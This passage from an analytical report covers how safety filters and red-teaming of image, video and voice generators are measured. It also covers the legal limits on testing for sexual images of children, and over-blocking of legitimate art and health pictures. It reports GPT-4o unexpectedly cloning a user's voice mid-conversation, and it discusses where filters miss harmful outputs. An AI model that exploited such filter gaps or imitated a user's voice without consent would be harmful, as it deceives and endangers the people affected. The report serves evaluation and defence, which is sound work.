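A better estimate needs an assumption about how many requests are as difficult as the test prompts. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 is, that makes 400,000 such requests a week, and about 4,400 of them would produce an unsafe picture at Sunburst's rate. A share of one in 1,000 would give about 44,000 unsafe pictures, and one in 100,000 would give about 440. The estimate depends far more on this assumption than on whether the rate is 1.09% or 1.64%.

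The success rate for real users could also be higher or lower than the test rate. Many people who ask for a prohibited picture do so clumsily, and the filters should stop them more often than they stop a professional red teamer. But a determined user can try again or copy wording that worked for someone else. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and fifty attempts about 42%. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts will never work and others will work repeatedly. A company that reruns its prompts, as OpenAI did for thinking mode, could report how many prompts succeeded at least once.

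The direct way to find the real-world rate is to grade a random sample of the pictures that users received, but the sample would have to be enormous. In the middle case above, roughly one picture in 900,000 is unsafe, so a sample of a million might well contain none. A practical alternative is to sample suspicious-looking accounts and requests more heavily, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. OpenAI says in its cards that it monitors live use, but it doesn't give a rate from that monitoring.

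### What video adds

A filter that checks one frame per second of video can miss prohibited content that appears briefly, but checking every frame creates many more chances for a false alarm. A fifteen-second clip at 24 frames per second has 360 frames. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 10,000, independently each time, it would block about 3.5% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but a threshold that works for single images may still be too strict for video.

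Sound can change what a clip means. Footage of a man talking at a desk may look harmless even if he is giving instructions for a scam. A transcript lets a text filter check the words, but it leaves out tone, most other sounds and whose voice it is. A clip can also show a harmful procedure in steps that each look innocent, so a filter needs information about the whole clip to catch it. OpenAI's filters for Sora 2 therefore scanned frames, written scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

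OpenAI tested those filters in September 2025. It ran the adversarial prompts through a helpful-only version of the video model, graded the clips and measured how the output filters handled the harmful and harmless ones. The false blocks below are calculated by subtracting OpenAI's figures for harmless clips that passed from the total for harmless clips.

| Policy area | Harmful clips caught (recall) | Harmless clips blocked |
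|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

This is more informative than the image cards in one important way, because it shows how often the filters block harmless clips. Self-harm had both the highest recall and the most false blocks, which suggests a deliberately strict setting. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 clips touching on self-harm are prohibited. At these rates, the filter would catch nearly all of the 100 but also block about 535 harmless clips, so about five of every six blocked clips would be harmless.

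The recall figures may be too favourable. A helpful-only model doesn't soften harmful requests, so its harmful clips are probably more blatant than those a safety-trained model would produce. In the Images 2.0 test, recall was nearly nine percentage points lower in the mode whose model had already turned more of the harmful requests into safe pictures. However, Sora's figures cover only the output filters, and the request check would have stopped some clips earlier. The false-block figures are also hard to apply to ordinary use, because the harmless clips seem to have come from the same adversarial prompts and may have been unusually close to breaking the rules. OpenAI doesn't report the number of clips in each area or confidence intervals.

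OpenAI added other protections at launch, including limits on uploads showing real people. It closed the Sora app in April 2026, so these results are now mainly useful as an example of how to report tests of other video generators.

### What outside benchmarks have found

Outside researchers have mostly reported worse results than the companies, partly because they look for different things. Zhu and colleagues tested eleven image generators on 669 requests and found that they refused only 2.45% on average. GPT Image 2, the developer version of ChatGPT Images 2.0, refused the most, at 5.38%. Its pictures also scored highest for how fully they carried out the harmful purpose (4.93 out of 5) and how usable they were for it (4.20). Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image refused almost no requests but scored lower on both measures (3.68 and 3.46). It also followed the prompts least faithfully. Across the generators,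 harm generally increased with ability.

In OpenAI's own tests, the same model let through only one or two pictures in a hundred. That is compatible with the result from Zhu's group because the two tests used different prompts. OpenAI's prompts targeted its policy areas, while Zhu's group asked for things like forged records and misleading posters. Some of those may not break OpenAI's rules, and a filter trained to find gore or nudity is unlikely to stop them. The weakest area in OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 was wrongdoing, which is probably the closest to what Zhu's group tested. The outside result points to a gap in what the company measures.

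Zhu and colleagues also tested safety filters on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful. Given only the picture, the five ready-made filters caught between 1.6% and 44.0%. ShieldGemma 2, one of Google's downloadable filters, flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them in this test. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter, caught 14.6% from the picture alone and 43.0% when also given the prompt. A company that checks outputs without the prompts may therefore miss many harmful outputs it could have caught.

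Better instructions helped even more. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of the harmful pictures when it applied a general safety policy. Zhu and colleagues then had it check, for each of the five harmful uses, whether the picture had the relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, and whether the design supported it. It also checked for an innocent context, such as a warning. With these checks it caught 90.8%, using about one and a half model calls per picture instead of one. It flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample of that size the actual rate of false blocks could still be as high as 1.5%. At 4 billion images a week, that would be 60 million images wrongly blocked. The researchers designed both the method and the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

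How a system avoids harm matters as well as how often it does so. Lee and colleagues distinguished refusals, in which the model declines in words, from blocks, in which the surrounding system returns an error or nothing. The open models they tested did neither. GPT-5 gave fewer harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mainly because it refused. In OpenAI's later test of Images 2.5, by contrast, more than three quarters of adversarial requests ended with a safe picture, which a benchmark that counts only refusals would score as a failure.

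*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven models, two of them image generators. According to the report's web page, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time on the existing T2ISafety benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter the request and draw something milder. Seedream 4.5 relied on blocking, and when its filters failed, the pictures tended to be highly toxic or disturbing. A single failure rate doesn't show this difference, so graders should record the severity of each failure as well as whether it occurred.

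These benchmarks all use still pictures. They can't show whether a filter follows a clip's sound or its sequence of events.

### Harmless pictures that the filters stop

Artists, journalists and health workers have the most reason to worry about over-blocking, because their legitimate work often resembles prohibited content. A life drawing contains nudity, a news illustration may show a war crime, and a leaflet on breast examination has to include pictures of breasts.

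There is little public evidence about how often generators block harmless requests. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that GPT Image 2 repeatedly blocked requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT, even with the moderation setting on "low". One request was for two women in goth make-up and leotards presenting a television aerobics show. The error message listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the model had generated the picture before the final check blocked it. This is one person's account, and the picture may have been more revealing than the request. Still, it suggests testers should try the same harmless prompts in both the app and the API.

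OpenAI's general answer to such complaints is that it is trying to balance safety with creative freedom and now gives more weight to real harm than to topic. The Sora 2 figures partly support this, because at least 94% of harmless clips passed in every area. The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards contain no comparable figure. The Images 2.5 results could even make over-blocking look like success, because the "unsafe generation blocked" column seems to count every block, even if the picture would have been acceptable.

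A test set of harmless prompts would fix this with little effort. If the filter wrongly blocks about 1% of harmless prompts, about 1,500 of them are enough to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. The company should report the rate separately for art, news and health, using that many prompts for each, because a filter could have a low average rate and still block a large share of medical pictures.

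## Testing for sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

In many countries, testers cannot check whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by generating images and grading them, because making such an image is a crime even for testing. Keeping the image for a grader may be another crime. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains proposed new powers to Parliament, the law either blocks companies from running these tests or exposes them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail.

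Releasing an untested model is risky too. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold, 2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk for providing a model that users misuse.

Nobody knows how much AI-made CSAM exists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it taken down, counted 426 AI-related items between January and October 2025, up from 199 a year earlier. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* calls these "cases", which could each be a web page with many pictures, while DIGIT, a technology news site, calls them pieces of material that the IWF removed. The figures cover only what the IWF learned about, so better searching would raise them even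 if the amount of material stayed the same. DIGIT also reported that images of children up to two years old rose from 5 in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

Surveys of victims often don't separate AI-made images from real ones. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian survey of nearly 1,300 teenage victims of online sexual abuse. The survey found that 23% of cases involved threats to share images, but it counted real and AI-made images together.

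### The British scheme for authorised testers

Britain has passed a law that could make this testing legal, but companies probably can't use it yet. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create legal defences for authorised testers. They could test whether someone built or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary system could create it. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defences will exist only once ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026.

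DIGIT wrongly reported in November 2025 that the government had approved charities and technology firms to carry out the tests. The government had only proposed an amendment to a bill.

The testers might include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The memorandum adds civil servants. The regulations may set conditions and fees for testers, and may make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on each authorisation, because the government expects the list of testers to change. In the House of Lords, a minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the scheme but wants the tests to be compulsory.

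The government has widened the scheme so that it could also cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Testers could also have a defence to the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", which section 75 of the Act will extend to guidance on creating CSAM. A red team's record of prompts that got past a filter might then count as such guidance, so a company should take legal advice before keeping one.

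Under Section 72, making, possessing or supplying a CSAM image generator will be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026) describes the offence as targeting models optimised for this purpose, which suggests that it is not aimed at general image models. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, a company that tunes a model to produce CSAM to test its filters could be committing this offence as well as making illegal images. Testers therefore can't use a helpful-only model to produce harmful examples, as OpenAI did for Sora 2.

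### The position in the United States

American law treats sexual images of real children differently from wholly artificial ones. In 1990 the Supreme Court let governments ban possession of sexual images of real children, even at home. The main federal statute for computer-generated images is section 1466A, which applies only if the image is legally obscene, according to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an article by the law firm Traverse Legal.

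The law on AI-made sexual images of children is less permissive for testers than a recent appeal decision makes it look. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, to produce such images, and of possessing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the appeal on 25 August 2026 (Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). According to Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, the court held that the constitution protects private possession at home of AI-made images that show no real person.

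This helps a company very little. Its offices are not a private home, and a test would have to produce the images, which Anderegg still faces a charge for doing. The company also could not rule out in advance that an output would resemble a real child.

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers have proposed a "safe harbor" to protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for this harm. Current law does not reliably distinguish a tester acting in good faith from a malicious user, which discourages companies from testing thoroughly. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, urged Congress to hold hearings on the idea in January 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. A safe harbor would help only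 companies that already want to test, and Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, which supports creating one, doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer.

### What testers can do lawfully

Without permission to generate CSAM, testers must rely on indirect evidence, starting with the training data. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* that it detects and removes this material from its training data so that the model does not learn to produce it, and reports confirmed cases to the authorities. A company can count only the material it removed, so it doesn't know how much it missed. Even a model trained on data with no CSAM could still generate it, because image models can combine things they learned separately.

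For that reason, testers also look at the model's lawful abilities one at a time. They can measure whether the model makes sexual images of adults when its filters are off and, in separate tests, how realistic its ordinary pictures of people are. They must never combine the two subjects. A model that cannot produce sexual content even without filters is much less worrying. If the model can, the company should assume that someone could misuse it and plan its filters accordingly. This approach can reveal a risk, but it can't give a failure rate.

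The request filter is easier to test because it works on text. Testers can disconnect the image generator, send written requests to the filter and record which ones it lets through. Including innocent requests, such as family beach pictures, medical diagrams and child-protection training for teachers, allows them to measure the false block rate as well as recall. The test does not cover the output filter or show what the model would have generated. A lawyer should review the prompts first, since written material can be illegal too.

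Companies can check uploaded pictures against lists of known CSAM. The lists contain hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from the files, so a company can search for the pictures without having copies of them. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends lists from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. One of NCMEC's lists is for AI-made images. The IWF offers a simpler service for small businesses. To test that the matching works, engineers can put hashes of harmless pictures on a test list and then upload those pictures. Hash matching is useful for checking training data and uploads, but it does very little for a generator's outputs, because they are new pictures that nobody has catalogued.

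Companies need classifiers to find new material, and François and colleagues describe two approaches. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed CSAM held by bodies such as NCMEC or the IWF. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids training on illegal images but misses material that lacks one of the two signals. A company can lawfully test the nudity detector on pictures of adults and the age estimator on ordinary photographs, but it still can't find out how well the two work together on actual CSAM.

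François and colleagues therefore propose closed evaluation servers. A body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a set of verified images, run a developer's classifier on them and return the results without showing the developer the images. This would measure recall on real material, although new generators might produce pictures unlike those in the set.

Even this would provide only half of the calculation used for Images 2.0. Tests on a closed server could measure how much CSAM the output filter misses, but measuring how often the model produces it requires making the images. A company therefore has no lawful way to calculate a full failure rate without an authorisation or a safe harbor.

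### The case for publishing classifier results

Very little public information is available on the accuracy of CSAM classifiers. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial products that detect new material. Two of these, Google's Content Safety API and Safer, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, account for most of the outside classifiers that platforms have disclosed using. A buyer usually can't find out how often a product misses AI-made images, whether it works equally well across skin tones, or which of the two approaches it uses. François and colleagues report that companies often give up on these tools because they cannot evaluate them.

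False alarms matter as much as misses. If a classifier checked 4 billion images a week and wrongly flagged one harmless image in 100,000, it would send about 40,000 harmless images to human reviewers each week. If a reviewer failed to catch one of these errors, the company might report an innocent parent to the authorities. Buyers need to know a classifier's error rates to set a sensible threshold and hire the right number of reviewers.

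Makers have several reasons for publishing so little. Describing a classifier's weaknesses might help offenders get around it. The test images are illegal to hold and require expert labelling, so there is no shared benchmark. The first company to publish imperfect results may look worse than rivals that publish nothing, because it has no competitor's figures for comparison. François and colleagues add that sellers have little incentive to be open when the market has so few of them.

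They reply to the first objection that secrecy alone is poor protection, because offenders find weaknesses by trial and error anyway, and that a company should have several layers of defence. This is a convincing argument for publishing overall recall, false block rates and comparisons between groups of people, but a less convincing one for publishing a detailed list of the kinds of pictures that get through. A company could publish the rates and show the list only to customers who need it. Several of the article's authors also work on open-source safety tools or at Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, so they have a professional interest in openness, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

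The April 2026 article described standard documentation as completely absent from this field. OpenAI has since published a model card for its own CSAM image classifier. That is a step forward, but a company's own test set and choice of threshold strongly affect its results. A fair comparison with the products from Thorn and Google would require an outside body to run all three on the same images.

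The need for reliable figures will probably grow. If Parliament approves rules from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, large platforms will have to look for previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027, according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

### Adults: testing for consent and identity

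For images of adults, a filter that looks only for nudity is inadequate because it doesn't check whether the person is real and has consented. A company's rules may allow a nude picture of an invented adult, but a picture of a real colleague in her underwear, made from her office portrait without her agreement, is abuse. The finished picture may not show whether the person is real.

British law now gives companies a strong reason to test for this. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The offence depends on whether a reasonable person would think the company made or supplied it for that use. A company has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. Good test records would presumably help prove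 this.

Testers need photographs of real adults who have given permission. Each volunteer should prove that they are over 18 and agree in writing to the kinds of edits, how long the company will keep the results, and who will see them. Few people will agree to sexual edits of themselves. For everyone else, testers should disconnect the generator and count any sexual request that the filters let through as a failure. AI-made faces are an alternative, but a system may treat them differently from real photographs, and they may happen to resemble a real person.

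Public figures need different tests because a model may have learned their faces in training, which lets a user ask for them by name. For a private person, the user usually has to upload a photograph. Testers shouldn't generate sexual images of a real politician or actor, since that would create the kind of image the test is meant to prevent and could be a crime. They can instead run these requests through the request filter without sending them to the model. The test set should also include requests for harmless pictures of public figures, such as political cartoons and an athlete competing in a swimsuit, to check that the filter isn't blocking everything.

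Clothing causes the most disagreement among graders. One workable rule is for graders to compare the result with the original photograph and ask whether the edit makes the person more exposed or more sexualised. Under this rule, a user could change the background of a swimwear advertisement but could not put the woman from an office portrait into a bikini. The rule would also stop a retailer from dressing a consenting model in its new swimwear, so a company might make an exception for businesses that can show releases signed by the people pictured.

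A basic test set would cover the following cases.

| Case | How to test it | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit of an adult's photograph | Volunteers of different ages, sexes, skin tones and styles of dress | Allow |
| Sexual edit of the same photograph | Generator off, unless the volunteer agreed to such edits | Block |
| The same edit with a claim that the person consents | As above | Block, unless the company can verify the claim |
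| Adult nudity with an invented person | Written request, with no photograph | Follow the company's rule on adult content |
| Satire or fashion involving a public figure | Full system | Allow |
| Sexual request about a public figure | Request filter only | Block |
| Swimwear, breastfeeding or medical pictures | Photographs from volunteers who agreed to this use | Allow if the edit adds no exposure or sexual meaning |
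| Several small edits in a row | Compare the last picture with the first | Block if the total change breaks the rule |

If anyone in a picture might be under 18, the system should treat that person as a child. Testers should not use photographs of children for any of these cases.

The company should report how many sexual edits of real people got through and how many ordinary edits it blocked. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it needs about 3,000 independent attempts, all of them blocked. It should also compare how often ordinary edits are wrongly blocked for men and for women, because a filter that treats women's bodies as inherently sexual could block most abusive requests and still stop many women from editing their own holiday photographs.

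## Testing voice models

Testers of voice models have to judge how a sentence sounds and whose voice speaks it, which a transcript doesn't record. OpenAI has published two fairly detailed accounts of how it tests voice models, one in 2024 and one in 2026. The newer tests are much better at finding prohibited content, but OpenAI published fewer figures about the voice itself in 2026.

### What each design needs

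In a chain of three models, the reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so ordinary text tests cover most of what the system can say. Testers mainly need to add checks for transcription mistakes. If the transcription model mistranscribes someone with a strong accent, both the language model and the text filter receive the wrong request. Transcription also discards the speaker's tone, so the language model can't respond to the distress of a user who says "I'm fine" while crying.

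A single speech-to-speech model can detect crying, but it can also produce any sound it has learned to make, including music or a voice the company never chose. Testers therefore have to examine the sound of its replies as well as the words.

With a full-duplex model, testers also have to check timing, because people interrupt the model, talk over it, fall silent, or turn to speak to someone else. OpenAI advertised at launch that GPT-Live also makes listening noises such as "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user is talking. If a user is explaining why she has stopped taking her medication, a "yeah" at the wrong moment could sound like approval, but a grader reading the transcript would hardly notice it.

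OpenAI measures timing as a matter of product quality. When it released GPT-Live-1 to developers, OpenAI reported that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, another of its voice models, on a test called Full Duplex Bench. Its launch tests covered pauses, interruptions, background speech and remarks meant for another person. They don't measure whether the model still refuses a harmful request when someone interrupts its refusal. A company could test this with fairly little extra work by putting harmful requests into the same kinds of conversation.

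Voice-cloning tools take a recording of someone speaking and a text, and read the text in that person's voice. Almost any text could be harmful in the wrong person's voice, so testing should mainly check whether the tool can establish that the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned.

### The GPT-4o method of 2024

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI adapted its existing text safety tests for GPT-4o, a single speech-to-speech model. OpenAI used a speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, to read the written prompts aloud, then fed the recordings to GPT-4o and graded a transcript of each answer. GPT-4o avoided prohibited content 93% of the time in speech and 95% in text, and avoided unnecessary refusals 82% of the time in speech and 81% in text. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned from text carried over well to speech.

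OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in this method. A synthetic voice reading a prompt doesn't reproduce the background noise, emotion and overlapping talk of a real conversation, and a transcript of the answer leaves out sound effects and changes of voice. Red teamers had also seen signs that echo, noise, poor recordings and interruptions made the model less safe, which the main test was unlikely to detect because it used clean speech. RedVox later reported a similar effect in most of the open models tested.

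More than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested the model in four phases from March to June 2024. In the first phase, ten people held single exchanges with an early version. By the last, 65 people were having real-time conversations through the iPhone app. Their findings led to several tests of risks specific to voice.

One risk was that GPT-4o occasionally copied the user's voice without being asked. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* describes an example in which the model shouted "No" in the middle of a conversation, then continued in a realistic clone of the other speaker's voice. OpenAI trained the model to use only approved voices it had created with actors, and added a classifier that checked the output as the model produced it. If the voice didn't match the chosen one, the system stopped the output.

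In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. Precision depends on how common the problem is in the test. If half of the test recordings were in the wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier also flagged about 4% of the recordings in the right voice. If only one real conversation in 10,000 went wrong, the same error rate would produce roughly 400 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI didn't publish the mix of recordings, so the real figure may be very different, but it admitted that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

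OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o would identify people by their voices. The model was supposed to refuse to name a celebrity saying something ordinary, but to recognise a famous quotation no matter who read it. Training raised correct refusals from 83% to 98% and correct answers from 70% to 83%, so most of the remaining errors were on harmless requests.

In a related test, OpenAI checked how GPT-4o handled requests to guess a speaker's traits. The model was meant to refuse to guess traits that no one can reliably hear, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about traits that a voice may reveal, such as an accent. It responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60% before it was trained to do this.

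A company can take this kind of caution too far, because a voice model should sometimes notice who is speaking, as with the children's questions in VoxSafeBench. OpenAI's examples of forbidden guesses don't include age, but a model that has learned to ignore everything about a speaker's voice might ignore age too. Testers should run cases where the model should notice the speaker's voice together with cases where it should ignore it, so that an improvement in one kind doesn't hide a decline in the other.

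### The GPT-Live tests of July 2026

For GPT-Live, OpenAI replaced the old text prompts with two sets designed for voice. The first came from real conversations that users had agreed to share, with personal details removed. The second consisted of difficult cases that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech.

The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), which it replaced, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini with the smaller AVM model. Each cell gives the old model's score followed by the new model's, and higher is better. OpenAI doesn't define the score in the card, but it is presumably the share of replies that complied with policy, the measure OpenAI uses for its text models.

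| Policy area | Real audio, main model | Real audio, mini | Synthetic, main model | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
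| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |

The models improved most clearly on requests for help with illegal or dangerous acts. On real audio, the main model's failure rate fell from 26% to 3% and the mini model's from 40% to 6%. Both models also did much better on self-harm. Results were weaker on mental health, where the main model failed on 10% of the real cases, the same rate as its predecessor, and the mini model failed on 16%. Free users get the mini model by default, so its lower scores probably apply to most ChatGPT Voice users.

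OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these failure rates do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use. It built the real-audio set around conversations in which AVM had not given ideal answers. If two models are equally safe but make different mistakes, the second will look better on a collection of the first model's mistakes. Some of the gain on real audio may therefore come from how OpenAI selected the cases, although selection alone is unlikely to explain a change as large as the one for illicit behaviour.

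The same selection makes the fall in the emotional reliance score from 0.88 to 0.82 harder to dismiss, because GPT-Live-1 did worse on a set that should have favoured it. OpenAI describes the fall as slight and not statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of conversations, but a six-point difference would normally be significant with more than about 300 per model, so the set was probably smaller. With 200 conversations per model, for instance, the true change could have been anything from a 13-point fall to a 1-point rise. OpenAI would need about 550 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is therefore compatible with both no change and a serious decline.

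On synthetic prompts, by contrast, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI attributes such differences to real users being more ambiguous, talking for longer and being more persistent, whereas the synthetic set tests clear cases drawn from policy. That seems plausible, especially for emotional reliance, because a user's attachment usually develops over many exchanges. A model can refuse to say it loves a user when asked once, but still encourage that belief over half an hour of sympathetic conversation.

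The synthetic set can include rare situations, and OpenAI can make it as large as it likes. The real set better reflects how people speak, but it includes only recordings from users who chose to share them, and people discussing a suicidal relative or an affair may be less likely to do so.

OpenAI has since published a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the scores above describe the previous version. The new version follows instructions better, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). That could make it more likely to follow a developer's safety rules, or more likely to carry out a harmful request, so the July scores may not apply to it.

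### Whether graders miss the tone

In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI says only that, for the test on real audio, it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response. It doesn't specify whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript. If GPT-Live received only the transcript, the test covered realistic wording but not realistic voices. The synthetic test did use audio as input. OpenAI doesn't explain for either test whether the grader received the reply as audio or text.

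If the grader only read the replies, it would miss some failures in how they sound. A model could give an acceptable answer about relationships in a seductive voice, sound bored while reading out a helpline number, or laugh at the wrong moment. These problems are probably much rarer than plainly prohibited answers, but they matter more when the overall failure rate is low. Suppose a text grader passes 97% of replies and 2% of those are unacceptable because of how they sound. The true failure rate would be almost 5% instead of 3%.

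A company can test whether grading transcripts is good enough by giving one group of people the transcripts and another group the recordings of the same conversations, then comparing their decisions. If the two groups nearly always agree, grading the text is good enough for most policy areas and much cheaper. The sample should include plenty of conversations about sex, self-harm and loneliness, where tone is most likely to change the judgement. An AI model that grades audio directly might also work, but the company would first need to check it against human listeners, since it could miss the same things as the model it is grading.

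### What the newer card leaves out

Early red teaming of GPT-Live led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model already complied with policy on impersonation, such as voice cloning. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but does not say how many testers, languages or successful attacks there were.

OpenAI's two cards make it possible to see which risks have published figures.

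| Risk | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-Live, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Text tests read aloud, 93% acceptable | Scores by policy area on real and synthetic prompts |
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Classifier with recall of 1.0 | Red teaming, no figures |
| Identifying a speaker | 98% correct refusals | Red teaming, no figures |
| Guessing traits from a voice | 84% handled correctly | Red teaming, no figures |
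| Noise, echo and other distortions | Anecdotal signs of weaker safety | Red teaming, no figures |
| Different accents | 27 English voices | None reported |
| Unnecessary refusals | Avoided 82% of the time | None reported |
| Political persuasion | Survey of more than 3,800 people | None reported |
| Emotional reliance | Observations during testing | 0.82 on real audio, 0.91 on synthetic |

The GPT-Live card doesn't show whether the model recognises celebrities by voice more often than GPT-4o did, or whether its higher safety scores come with more unnecessary refusals. OpenAI built tests for both in 2024, so rerunning them would have taken relatively little work. It may well have repeated some of the older tests without publishing the results.

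### Stopping speech that has already begun

A system that waits for the whole reply before playing it can check every word, but this makes the conversation very slow. OpenAI reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o, similar to that of a person. If a filter needs one second of speech to judge a reply and another 0.3 seconds to run, holding back the sound for that long would raise the response time to about 1.6 seconds, five times as long. Without the delay, a model speaking at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute would say about three words before the filter could stop it.

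The damage done by letting a user hear three words before the audio stops depends on the type of harm. Explaining how to make a weapon takes minutes, so stopping after a few seconds prevents nearly all of the damage, but a slur or a sexual remark to a child does harm immediately. A company could therefore delay the audio slightly longer in conversations that already look risky, such as those on a teenager's account, without adding that delay to the rest.

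For GPT-Live, OpenAI checks both what the user says and what the model says, so it can sometimes act before a harmful answer begins. The system can steer the model, play a spoken warning or, as the strongest response, end the call. The milder responses require less certainty, because steering the model away from a harmless topic is a small annoyance, whereas hanging up on someone by mistake is serious.

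False alarms also add up over a long call. Quartz (2026) reported that Atty Eleti, who leads ChatGPT Voice, had held conversations of 30 to 40 minutes with the new mode. A filter that checks every two seconds would run 900 times in half an hour. If each check had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 9% of harmless half-hour calls would have at least one. If the chance were one in 100,000, the share would be just under 1%. The real figures would be lower because successive checks cover similar speech. Even so, a filter that works well on short clips could interrupt long conversations too often.

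Ending the call can itself be dangerous when someone is talking about suicide. If a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's shows signs of possible self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parent. With advice from clinicians, testers should act out these conversations to the end and record what the caller hears in the last few seconds.

OpenAI hasn't published the recall or speed of GPT-Live's live checks. The most useful measurement would be how many seconds of prohibited speech the user hears before the system stops it. The company should report the slowest cases as well as the average, along with the share of harmless calls that the system interrupts or ends.

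### Cloned voices and fraud by telephone

Developers can apply to OpenAI for a custom GPT-Live voice, so somebody has to check that the voice belongs to the person who agreed to its use. One common-sense method is to have the speaker read aloud a sentence chosen on the spot and compare that reading with the uploaded recording.

To test such a check, a company needs volunteers who agree to let strangers try to clone their voices. The tests should include the volunteer's own live speech, which the tool should accept, as well as another person's speech and old recordings of the volunteer, which it should reject. The company should also recruit people with hoarse or impaired speech. Someone losing her voice to illness has one of the best reasons to clone it, but the tool might reject her if it compares her speech too strictly with her older recordings.

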